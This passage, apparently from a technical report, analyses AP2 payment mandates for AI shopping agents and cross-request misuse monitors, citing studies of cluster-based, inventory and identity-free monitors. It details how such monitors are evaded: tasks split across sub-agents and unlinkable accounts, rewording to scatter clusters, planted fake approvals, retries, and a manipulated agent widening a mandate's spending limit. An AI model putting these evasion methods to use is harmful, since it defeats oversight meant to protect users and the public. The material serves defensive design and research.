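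The right-hand column is inferred from which mandates each role receives, so a company with several roles would see more. A marketplace can also hide information from everyone else. Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate may name only the marketplace, even if another seller set the price and supplied the goods.

### Privacy for the user and less context for the gate

AP2 separates the basket from the payment to protect the user's privacy. It also uses selective disclosure, a way to reveal part of a signed document without invalidating the signature. In place of each private item, the document contains a hash of that item and a random number. To reveal an item, the agent sends it with its random number, and the recipient checks that the two produce the hash in the document.

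Suppose the user permits purchases from either of two merchants. The agent reveals only the name of the merchant it chose. It can't get around the limit by revealing nothing, because the chosen merchant has to be among the names it reveals. In the trainers example, the $200 maximum is in the open payment mandate itself, and only the merchant's name is hashed.

AP2 requires agents to reveal only what the recipient needs to check the purchase. This is sensible for shoppers, since a shoe shop doesn't need to know where else its customer was willing to shop. But it also removes some of the evidence a gate could use to tell a harmful plan from ordinary shopping. When the agent buys the trainers, the credential provider sees a $199 payment to one merchant and the limits it must satisfy, and it would see the same if the basket contained something else at that price.

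The provider can't identify the basket's contents from its hash. The merchant's signature has to include a random element, which prevents the provider from hashing likely baskets until one matches.

A gate can get more information if the parties agree to share mandates more widely. AP2 allows this but doesn't describe how to do it. The specification suggests that a future version could let someone request a checkout mandate by quoting the payment's `transaction_id`. At present, the records are joined mainly for disputes, where the mandates and receipts together can show what each party approved. A credential provider that wanted to inspect the basket before releasing the money would need its own arrangement with the merchant or the shopping agent.

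### One $500 budget and three merchants

Suppose a user gives an agent a $500 budget to furnish a home office. The agent buys a desk, a chair and a lamp from three merchants for $200 each, spending $600 in total. Each merchant sees only its own sale, which is well under $500.

AP2 has a budget limit for this. The rule in AP2 is:

amount requested + total of earlier payments under the mandate ≤ budget

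Each approved amount has to be added to the total. The first two payments bring it to $400, and the third would bring it to $600, so that payment fails.

The rule requires a running total but doesn't name anyone to keep it. The specification does require the credential provider, and the card network if it takes part, to check a payment against all the limits in an open payment mandate. The budget is one of those limits, so they seem to be responsible for keeping the total. This is an inference, so an implementer should settle the point in writing before relying on it.

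The shopping agent also keeps track of what remains of a mandate after each receipt, but its count can't be the safeguard because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The merchants can't keep the total either, because none of them sees the other sales.

Even a credential provider that keeps a careful total can miss part of the spending, because a mandate may permit several payment methods, and these could belong to different providers. If one provider handles the desk and the chair for $400 and another handles the lamp for $200, each counts only its own payments. Both approve, and the user has spent $600. A card network could add up the payments if it received the mandates from both providers, but AP2 doesn't specify whether they share them with the network. The simplest precaution is to limit each budget to one provider.

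A shared budget also conflicts with the item list. An open payment mandate points to one open checkout mandate. If that checkout mandate lists a desk, a chair and a lamp, every basket has to contain all three, because AP2 doesn't yet let an agent split the list between purchases. The user could leave out the list, but then the merchants couldn't check what the agent was buying. If the user instead signed a separate pair of mandates for each item, no single mandate would contain the $500 limit. This conflict also follows from reading the rules together, and a later version may fix it, since the documentation mentions splitting as a possible extension.

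Whoever keeps the total also has to solve some practical problems. Two requests can arrive at the same moment, so the provider should reserve the money before it answers either one. The budget rule doesn't cover refunds or purchases that fail after approval. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents but gives an example of 100.50, and its example budget is 1000.00. A program that read a budget of 50,000 cents as 50,000 dollars would allow a hundred times too much spending.

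### Using the same mandate twice

According to Aviv and colleagues, Lan and colleagues had earlier found a more basic problem in version 0.1 of AP2. An attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to another transaction without detection. Security researchers call the second a context-binding failure, because the authorisation isn't firmly tied to its intended transaction. Version 0.2 added defences, including the hashes that tie a closed mandate to its open one.

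Protection is weaker against an agent that uses one open mandate twice. Unless the mandate allows repeat purchases, the agent must not try a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require it.

AP2 therefore places the duty on its least trusted party. It suggests that conventional code inside the shopping agent check each mandate before signing it. This can restrain a manipulated language model, but not a fraudster who runs the whole agent. A credential provider should treat the optional check as compulsory and keep its own lasting record of used mandates, as any payment gate should do with authorisations.

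### Errors in the checks themselves

A hash protects a payment only if the software compares it with the right value. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps of this kind in AP2 and three other protocols. They modeled the rules and used Tamarin, a program that searches possible message sequences for one that breaks a stated property. In these models, the attacker controls the network and the agent may do anything the protocol allows.

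Of the 86 cases they examined, 46 reproduced known problems or tested the method, and 40 were new findings, 10 of them in AP2. For each problem, they changed the model as little as possible and proved that the change fixed it.

One AP2 finding is that the software developers use to check payment mandates can confirm that a payment refers to the right open checkout mandate without confirming that it belongs to the final basket. It makes the second check only if the developer's program supplies the expected hash. When the researchers supplied it, the software rejected the mismatch. A credential provider's program should therefore always supply the values for both checks.

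The software checks merchants against the list of permitted payees by comparing identifiers, but if these are empty it compares names and websites. In a test, it accepted a different merchant with the same name and website as the permitted one. This could easily happen by accident, since the documentation requires an identifier but leaves it out of its examples of permitted merchants. A gate that adds up payments to each merchant would make the same mistake if it relied on names.

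Jiang and colleagues say the 40 findings are not 40 demonstrated weaknesses in working payment systems. The models omit anything a real company adds, and the payment processor might well notice that the merchant is wrong. The two software tests are stronger evidence than the models alone, because they show what the published code accepts.

### Attacks on a test system

Aviv and colleagues studied the wider system around the mandates, including the messages between agents and the tools they use. They listed 48 threats and rated each one in five possible arrangements of AP2. These included one shopping agent dealing with one merchant agent, a marketplace, and agents on both sides using the same tool server. They rated eight threats high in at least one arrangement.

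The rating averages two scores out of 10 and multiplies the result by 0.97, because the attacks had been demonstrated but not seen in real use. One score measures severity in the conventional way. The other measures how far features of AI agents, such as memory and unpredictability, make the threat worse. Misleading an agent before anyone signs the mandate scores 8.3 and 6.5:

(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

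An overall rating of 7.0 or more counts as high. Reusing a mandate has a higher conventional score, 8.9, but AI contributes less to the threat, so its overall rating is only 6.3, or 6.7 if several agents can use the mandate at once. The eight threats rated high are therefore not necessarily the most damaging, and the other 40 still matter to anyone running a payment gate.

Eight other experts scored 25 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original rating. This agreement shows that people apply the method consistently, but not how likely the attacks are.

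No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own test system. They demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight threats rated high.

| What went wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent prepared a mandate with broader limits than the user had asked for | Show the exact maximum before signing, and warn if any payee is allowed |
| The credential provider trusted a connection without checking which party was using it | Require a signed statement of the caller's role and transaction with every call |
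| A credential provider serving several merchants gave one of them a token meant for another's customer | Record which merchant each approval belongs to, and check it |
| The agent accepted a look-alike address and fell back to version 0.1 | Accept only an exact match with a known address |
| The agent wrote its own low risk score, and the credential provider believed it | Accept risk information only if an authorised source has signed it |

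The second attack is a version of the confused deputy problem. The last one shows a risk of giving a gate more context. AP2 has an optional field for risk information, which the trusted surface is supposed to collect. According to Aviv and colleagues, the shopping agent fills in this field in Google's sample software, and nobody checks where the information came from. A fraudster with a stolen card could then run an agent that supplies favorable risk information about its own payment.

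The test system shows that these attacks can work when a developer makes certain choices, such as trusting unsigned risk information. It doesn't show how many developers will make those choices, or whether a bank's own fraud checks would stop the payment.

### A genuine signature on the wrong limits

The first attack in the table matters most for a gate because the user's signature was genuine and every later check passed. It begins when a user asks for one camera at no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it.

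The agent has a helper that compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. The helper was supposed to flag an amount that was too high or a missing restriction, but after a change to its instructions, it accepts such differences when circumstances seem to justify them. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and its quote doesn't name a payee. The agent responds by creating an open mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone.

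The trusted surface shows the user the $80 ceiling, described as headroom. The user sees no warning and approves. Later the merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the purchase. The credential provider finds a genuine signature, the right agent, a matching hash and an amount within the limit, so it releases the money.

The signature proves that someone with the right key approved these limits. It doesn't prove that the agent correctly translated the user's words into limits, or that the user understood what they were approving. The credential provider can't distinguish this mandate from one approved by a user who was happy to spend $80.

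The user's original words would help, but neither kind of mandate has a standard field for them, and AP2 protects conversations with the agent. A company could add a field, but it would have to prevent the agent from editing it. It might be simpler for the user to type the maximum price directly into the trusted surface before the agent prepares the mandate. Conventional code could then refuse any mandate with a higher limit. Aviv and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which the trusted surface rejects any maximum above the user's own. This approach works for prices and named merchants, but it would be harder to check that the camera is the one the user had in mind.

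### When the buyer has the harmful plan

AP2 is mainly meant to stop an agent, a merchant or a thief from spending a user's money without permission. It helps a gate much less when the harmful plan is the user's own. A user could buy the parts for a harmful project from three merchants and truthfully sign every mandate, with correct limits. Each merchant would see an ordinary sale, and the credential provider would see three ordinary payments but none of the items.

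The three $4,900 payments to the new supplier are further from what AP2 covers. They pass through several agents in a company, and AP2's current scope doesn't include how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another. The documentation also still lists real-time bank transfers as planned. If the company used mandates anyway, three departments could each sign one for $4,900, and every payment would be valid on its own. The hashes connect each payment to its own basket but not to purchases made under other open mandates.

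## Combining evidence across requests

A cross-request monitor looks for the connections between payments that AP2's hashes don't record. Whoever builds one has to make five choices:

1. The linking key, which is the feature that puts requests in the same group.
2. The time window, or how long a request stays in the group.
3. What the monitor accumulates, such as money or suspicion.
4. The threshold at which a group gets a closer look.
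5. Who may see the pooled records.

### The linking key and the time window

In the supplier case, three agents each request a $4,900 payment to the same account. Whether the payment agent notices the combined excess depends on the key used to link the requests.

| Linking key | What the payment agent finds | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting agent | Three separate totals of $4,900 | Use another agent |
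| Principal | $14,700 if one person is behind the requests, or three totals of $4,900 if three departments ordered | Persuade colleagues to submit requests |
| Payee's account | $14,700 against a cap of $10,000 | Open more accounts |
| Company account that pays | $14,700 plus everything else the company paid that week | Hard to avoid, but ordinary spending hides the excess |
| Similar content | The three requests, along with any other invoices that look like them | Reword the invoices |

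The company's policy caps payments to a new supplier, so the payment agent has to add them up by payee. When a monitor is meant to detect misuse in general, no rule specifies which feature to group requests by, so the designer has to guess which one will be hardest to vary in a harmful plan.

Someone who knows that the payment agent totals payments by payee could set up three suppliers with separate accounts, which would bring each total back to $4,900. The agent could also total payments by account owner. But each extra way of grouping payments can make more honest payments look suspicious.

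The time window matters just as much. If the company's week starts on Monday, payments on Thursday, Friday and the following Monday total $9,800 in the first week and $4,900 in the second, so all three pass. A rolling seven-day window puts the total at $14,700, which is over the $10,000 cap. A three-month window would catch slower plans, but an honest supplier who receives $1,000 a week would exceed the same cap in the eleventh week, so the cap has to grow with the window.

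### How US law adds up cash

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could otherwise avoid the report by splitting the money into smaller transactions. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must therefore treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and cash paid in and cash paid out are totaled separately.

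The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, applied an earlier version of the rule to a case much like the supplier case. In FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money transmitter on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the transmitter knows about both, so it has to file the report. The same would be true if the customer had named two recipients, because the transmitter took in $14,000 from one person. If a single recipient then collected the $14,000 in cash, that would require another report.

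The payment agent is in the transmitter's position, since it receives all three requests while each requesting agent knows only its own. The ruling suggests a sensible principle for AI agents too, that whoever already has the records should be responsible for adding them up.

The reporting rule applies to each institution separately. If the customer had used two unrelated transmitters, neither would have known of more than $7,000. A separate law, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo), makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the reports, even across several institutions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, explains that the transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day to count as structuring.

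A bank needs only amounts and a name to add up a customer's cash transactions, but whether they count as structuring depends on the customer's purpose. Likewise, the payment agent can enforce the weekly cap by adding up the three payments, but a total of $14,700 doesn't show that anyone chose $4,900 to stay under the $5,000 limit. The law requires a report when cash totals more than $10,000, whatever the purpose, but doesn't require the bank to refuse the transaction. A gate could also send requests for review instead of blocking them when their total is one that honest people often reach.

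### Adding up suspicion

A monitor that looks for misuse in general has to accumulate weak signs instead of dollars. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose that 1 group of requests in 10,000 belongs to a harmful plan, and that each sign is three times as common in harmful requests as in honest ones. One sign raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.03%. Eight signs have a combined ratio of 3⁸, or 6,561, which raises the probability to about 40%.

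Independence is a strong assumption. Eight copies of one request provide barely more evidence than one, and an honest security tester could produce all eight signs for the same innocent reason. A monitor should at least remove duplicates before adding up the evidence.

The monitor also can't keep everything. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested what to keep, using harmful biology and cybersecurity questions that an attacker had split into harmless-looking ones. A monitor that kept only a user's latest questions failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless questions, because these pushed out the ones that were part of the attack. Another monitor kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious questions, from a history of up to 400, and had a language model read them together.

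They measured the benefit by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). With Llama-3-70B as the monitor, AUC was 0.71 for single questions and 0.86 for the stored collection. A smaller model they trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Harmless filler still caused many more false alarms. The method also assumes the provider can trace every question to one user.

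### A monitor that groups similar requests

Some of the same researchers later built a monitor that doesn't depend on a single user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes how it handles each new request:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
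3. The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. The new request joins the nearest cluster, or starts its own if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score and drops duplicates. The system adds up the cluster's highest scores.
5. If the request is suspicious by itself, or the cluster's sum is high and includes enough suspicious records, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious records. It then allows or refuses the request.

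Several moderate scores can together trigger a review even if none would do so alone. The monitor is fast because it compares each request with the cluster centres rather than every earlier record, and because few requests reach the last step. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports that the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

To test their monitor, the researchers built an attack in which a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, supervised several GPT-5.2 sub-agents. Each sub-agent received one piece of a hacking exercise, usually described as ordinary engineering. The weak model solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% with up to ten sub-agents. The researchers then mixed the sub-agents' conversations with harmless ones, mostly about coding and web tasks, and compared their monitor with one that judged each conversation separately.

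| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering helps, but the monitor that judged each conversation alone did better than one might expect. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, so an attack with many parts gives even a simple monitor many chances to catch it. Much of the attack may already be complete by the time a request is refused.

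The researchers report that using clusters led to detection about 30% earlier. In the setting with more harmless traffic, their measure of harmful steps before detection was 25.4 with clusters and 37.2 without. This measure counts a missed campaign as caught at its last step. The cluster monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the other caught 68.3%, so part of the gain comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching each one sooner.

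They also report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show by how much, because its rows have different refusal rates. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a refusal rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless ones. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so at the same rate it would refuse even more harmless conversations for each harmful one.

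Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities and with full access to scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could spread one attack over neighbouring clusters, so the monitor now checks a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous records also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious records.

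Some testers planted fake approvals and fake monitor results in their requests to mislead the reviewing model. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). A gate that reads pooled text can therefore be misled by instructions in other people's requests as well as in the one it is judging. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, because attackers reused similar wording under different identities.

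Similar wording is probably a poor way to link payment requests. A request for $4,900 to one supplier looks much like thousands of honest requests, while the account number links the three payments exactly. Similarity is more useful where requests contain a lot of text or code, as they do at a release gate.

### Counting what a user has obtained

A suspicion score can miss a part that looks completely harmless. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, instead keep an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first divide each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires. For phishing, these might include a form that collects passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which capabilities they demonstrate. Magnet adds these to the user's inventory:

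inventory = capabilities from session 1 ∪ capabilities from session 2 ∪ …

It flags the user when the inventory contains at least a chosen fraction of the capabilities needed for any one attack. Repeating a session adds nothing to the inventory, and harmless sessions don't lower the fraction.

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 histories. The counts below assume that half were attacks, which fits all the percentages they report.

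| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement comes from looking beyond a single session. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that reads 20 messages. When the researchers repeated one session 25 times to crowd out the rest, Magnet caught 66% of attacks and the other detector caught 43%. At 15 repetitions, however, the other detector was ahead, 71% to 62%, so these figures are noisy.

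Magnet raised false alarms on 6 of the 168 histories without a successful attack. At that rate, if 1 user in 10,000 were an attacker, it would flag about 480 honest users for each attacker it caught. The rate for ordinary users may be lower, because those histories included failed attack attempts.

If the inventory never drops old entries, an honest user's separate projects can also add up to something that looks like an attack. A web developer could build a login form in March, an email system in June and a hosting script in October, all for honest reasons. (This is an inference, as the study didn't follow honest users for months.) A release gate could keep an inventory for each target system instead of each user. In the earlier example of three changes that together expose customer records, the database's inventory would list all three, whichever agents requested them. A permission can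 be withdrawn, unlike a user's knowledge, so the gate should remove withdrawn permissions from the inventory.

Magnet recognises only attacks that an expert has already divided into parts, and it assumes that the attacker keeps one user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest payment instruments, device fingerprints and internet addresses as keys that are harder to spread over several accounts.

### Linking requests without identities

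In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request. Ordinary similarity isn't enough to link requests, because the parts of a harmful task may be about quite different subjects. They therefore trained a small model to give parts of the same harmful task similar lists of numbers. Training also pushed harmless requests away from harmful ones, without pulling the harmless ones together.

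TwinGate first uses a general-purpose model to look for a nearly identical earlier request. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained model and applies this rule:

block if similarity to the closest earlier request > threshold

The first part of a divided task gets through because there is nothing to compare it with. In one test, the first part TwinGate blocked was at position 2.65 in the sequence, on average. Overall, it stopped at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks it hadn't seen in training, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It also cut an automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%, or to 18% when the attacker knew the model's weights and could design requests to avoid detection.

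These are impressive results for a system that doesn't know who sent each request, but 0.2% of a million requests is 2,000. The harmless requests also came from general collections of instructions, so they don't appear to include many matched benign requests. If an honest person asks a question that a stranger also needs answered for a harmful plan, TwinGate may block it because of what the stranger asked earlier. The test doesn't measure how often this would happen.

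Memory limits how far back TwinGate can compare requests. One graphics processor could hold 6 million earlier requests, and at 7 million the slowest responses took more than 840 milliseconds. The test ran at 1,000 requests per second, which would fill the memory in 100 minutes. Merging similar old requests let TwinGate keep most of its accuracy with enough storage for only a quarter of the traffic, which would extend the window to nearly seven hours. A large provider would need much more memory to catch a plan carried out over a week.

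### What the reviewing model should judge

Most of these monitors eventually ask a language model to read several records. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* can help developers decide what to ask it. The benchmark compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, mostly written by one AI model. Each monitor reads a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test combining evidence across accounts.

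The table gives results for four configurations that used the model Gemma 4. Each could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A flag was on time if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the harmful goal.

| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks flagged | Divided tasks flagged on time | AUC for instructions planted in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
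| The agent's current action, seen alone | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation as background | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotes that a model picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

Showing the monitor earlier messages helped it find divided tasks. Asking it to judge the current action rather than the conversation's general purpose helped it flag those tasks at the right time and recognise planted instructions. This suits a gate, which always has a specific action to decide on. The figures for on-time flagging are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. With thresholds chosen beforehand, the figures for divided tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

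Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A payment gate can use an early flag without refusing anything, for example by noting that a new supplier record looks odd and checking the first payment more closely. The 10% allowance for false alarms would be far too high for payments, though, since it could delay payment to one honest supplier in ten.

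### Honest people in the wrong group

A bad linking key can combine several innocent histories into a suspicious one. Suppose 200 people in an office share one internet address, and each has a 1% chance of making an innocent request that looks mildly suspicious in a given week. If their requests are independent, there is a 32% chance that the address produces at least three that week. A monitor that reviews any address with three or more in a week would review this office about one week in three.

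Bank regulators face the same difficulty with businesses that share an owner. In one ruling, FinCEN considered a Mr Smith who owned several businesses and paid all their employees from one account. It said that all the facts and circumstances determine whether transactions are on behalf of the same person. FinCEN later described the ruling as specific to an owner who routinely used one business's money to pay the others' expenses. A payment gate could likewise treat a shared owner or address as a reason to look for stronger links, such as money moving between the accounts.

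Similar requests from different people can also have an innocent common cause. In the cluster monitor, the reviewing model is instructed to treat repeated offensive steps across sessions as strong evidence of misuse, but a class of security students with the same homework would produce that pattern too. The instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

Someone could even cause a wrong match on purpose by submitting suspicious invoices in a competitor's name until the payment agent stops paying the competitor. Sun and colleagues tried to poison TwinGate's memory in a comparable way, and its false alarm rate stayed at about 0.2%. That result doesn't apply to a payee total, because anyone who can submit an invoice might be able to influence it. Only payments that the agent has approved should therefore count towards the weekly cap, and the agent should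 record rejected requests separately.

When requests appear to match, it is usually better for an agent to ask about the connection than to accuse the requester of wrongdoing. If the third payment would take the total over the cap, the payment agent can hold it and ask whether the three orders belong together.

### Who sees the pooled records

Pooling also puts information about many people in one place. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions. With most of the models tested, monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request as soon as it arose. If a pooled monitor saved those flags, a refused request could count against someone weeks later.

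Sun and colleagues say that keeping users' data indefinitely violates privacy principles. How much a monitor has to keep depends on what it accumulates. A weekly cap needs only the payee, amount and date of each payment, and the payment agent can delete them after seven days. The cluster monitor has to store the text of suspicious conversations, because a language model may need to read them later. A reasonable arrangement is for a conventional program to keep the totals and open the full records to a reviewer only when a group passes the threshold. (This arrangement is an inference, not a tested design.)

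A refusal can reveal information about other requests. If the payment agent tells one department that the supplier has reached its weekly cap, the department learns that someone else is paying the same supplier. This hardly matters within a company, but it could be a serious leak if the gate serves competing companies.

Rival organisations have good reasons not to pool their records, since a list of payments shows who their suppliers are and how much they buy. They could share hashes of account numbers instead, but two organisations can match an account only if both calculate the same hash for it, so they can't each add their own random number to stop others from guessing account numbers and checking them against the hashes. A secret key shared by the participating organisations would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the participants. A trusted intermediary could compare the records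 and return only a warning, though it would then hold everyone's data.

The organisations would also have to agree on what counts as too much, since the $10,000 cap is one company's policy. If three unrelated companies each pay a new supplier $4,900 in the same week, the total is again $14,700, but none of them has broken a rule and the supplier may just be doing well. Pooling would help more with facts that are suspicious no matter who reports them, such as a bank account that has already received payments for forged invoices.

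## When requests cannot be linked to one another

A cross-request monitor can link the parts of a plan only if they share something, such as an account, a payee or similar wording. Someone who knows this can send each part under a new identity, word it like an ordinary request and combine the results where the monitor can't see them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether any monitor can still stop such a plan without turning away many honest users.

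Sun and colleagues studied services that answer requests with a language model, such as coding assistants, and their findings are mostly discouraging. Four months earlier, a different team, also with Sun as first author, had reported good results for TwinGate. The later study includes a harder test of TwinGate.

### Who asks and who combines the answers

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is any person or group that can combine a set of answers, such as one person with 20 accounts or three colleagues who share a folder.

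Whether a plan succeeds depends on the coalition, the group that shares answers, but the service can see only which requests are linkable, and the two groupings often don't match. A person with 20 unconnected accounts is one coalition but looks like 20 users. An office that shares an account looks like one user but may contain many people who never exchange answers.

Sun and colleagues' theory gives the monitor more than any real one would have: the full history of everyone's requests, the correct linkable group for each, unlimited computing power and, optionally, perfect knowledge of what each answer would provide. It lacks only the knowledge of who combines the answers. No real monitor that also lacks this knowledge can do better, because the theoretical one could ignore its extra information and copy the real one's decisions.

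### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a harmful program needs three functions, each of which honest developers often ask for. Three accounts that the service can't connect each ask for a different one. The accounts might belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers with separate projects. The text, timing and account details are the same in both cases.

The look-alike test for single requests also applies to a whole history. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information whether the three requests come from one owner or three strangers, so it makes the same decision (assuming that any coin it tosses to decide lands the same way). The history is therefore still identical when the second request arrives, so that decision is the same too, and so is the third. If the monitor allows all three requests, a single owner gets the harmful program.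 If it refuses any of them, it turns away an innocent person when the requests come from three strangers.

Analysing the history further doesn't help. The service could draft an answer, calculate a suspicion score or group similar requests, but it would get the same result in both cases because it starts from the same record. Only information from outside the record, such as proof that two accounts have the same owner, could distinguish the two cases.

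The argument doesn't show that refusing is always wrong. If nearly all such trios came from attackers, a service might reasonably refuse them. The next result shows what the service would lose by doing so.

### The price of stopping one attempt

Suppose the attacker tries each part once, and nothing visible distinguishes each of the attacker's requests from the matched benign ones. During the attack, honest users make 4 requests for function A, 10 for B and 25 for C.

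The monitor needs to block only one function to ruin the plan, and blocking A means refusing the fewest honest requests. The monitor receives five requests for A, each equally likely to be the attacker's. However it chooses which ones to refuse, it will on average refuse four honest requests for each attack it stops. It would refuse 10 if it blocked B instead, and 25 if it blocked C.

If the monitor refuses all five requests for A, the plan fails and four honest users go without. If that is too many, it can toss a coin and refuse all five only on heads. The attack then succeeds half the time, and the monitor refuses two honest requests on average. In general, the best it can do is

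attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

*B* is the expected number of matched benign requests that the monitor refuses during the attack. *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every harmful plan. *D* is calculated by finding the function with the fewest matched benign requests in each plan and adding up those numbers. In the example, *D* is 4, so refusing two matched benign requests on average leaves an attack success rate of 1 − 2/4, or 50%.

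Suppose there is a second harmful plan, and its function with the fewest matched benign requests has six. *D* rises to 10, and the same two refusals leave a success rate of 80%. The monitor should use one coin toss for both plans, so that it blocks both or neither. The chance that at least one plan succeeds is then 80%, compared with 96% for separate tosses.

The formula assumes that different plans need different functions. If they share some, one refusal can disrupt several plans. In the researchers' data, when plans shared 80% of the functions, stopping every plan required refusing 13.4% of matched benign requests, down from 17.5%.

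### Regular customers and newcomers

The monitor can do better if it can recognise honest users. Suppose all the honest requests for function A come from one established account, while the attacker uses a new one. The monitor can refuse the new account and serve the established one. It may wrongly refuse an honest account's first request, but this matters less the more often that account returns.

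The study's results depended heavily on how honest requests were grouped. When the honest requests for each function came from one stable group, stopping every one-attempt plan meant denying about 0.8% of matched benign requests. When every honest job came from a new identity, it meant denying 17.5%. The study also tested 800 random groupings between these extremes, using a rule that blocked newcomers and a false denial rate of 1%. The median attack success rate was 80.2%, and 90% of the groupings gave a rate between 36% and 91%.

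A rule against newcomers stops helping when honest users also have new identities, because it then affects everyone equally. An attacker can also open an account early and use it for ordinary requests until it looks established. For a payment agent, suspicion of new suppliers probably works well at a company that has used the same 20 suppliers for years, and badly at one that adds new suppliers every week.

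### How retries change the result

Sun and colleagues extend the formula to an attacker who can try each part up to *R* times:

attack success = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × *β*)))

Here *β* is the false denial rate among matched benign requests, including honest users' retries, and *d* is the false denial rate at which the monitor could stop every plan if nobody retried.

Suppose the false denial rate is 1% and *d* is 0.0506, the value for the median random grouping. With one attempt, 0.01 ÷ 0.0506 is about 0.198, so the attack succeeds 80.2% of the time. With 16 attempts, the denominator becomes 0.0506 × (16 − 0.15), or about 0.802. The quotient falls to about 0.012, and the success rate rises to 98.8%.

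| Attempts allowed | Attack success | Honest jobs that never get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.13% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.06% |

Retries help the attacker because the monitor can stop the plan only by refusing all 16 attempts. It must then also refuse all 16 attempts by an honest user who wants the same function, which uses up its allowance of false denials 16 times as fast.

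The right-hand column shows that this effect depends on which share the designer limits. If the designer limits the share of honest jobs that never get through to 1%, instead of the share of refused requests, attack success stays at 80.2% however many retries there are. Sun and colleagues also give this version of the formula. It seems the better measure for payments, since refusing the same invoice 16 times leaves only one supplier unpaid. The agent would have to recognise a reworded request for the same payment and refuse it again.

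The attacker also benefits from learning from refusals. Each decision reveals a little about which wording, timing and kinds of account get through. The monitor gets no comparable feedback on whether it refused an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, an attacker that used a standard learning method had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that always presented its requests the same way.

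### A test with matched benign requests

To test actual monitors, Sun and colleagues needed harmful tasks whose parts honest people might also request. They screened 491 synthetic programming tasks with unauthorised purposes, keeping a task only if two commercial models refused the whole task and the attacker's own model failed at it without help. The protected service, which used DeepSeek's models, also had to answer every part, and the combined code had to work.

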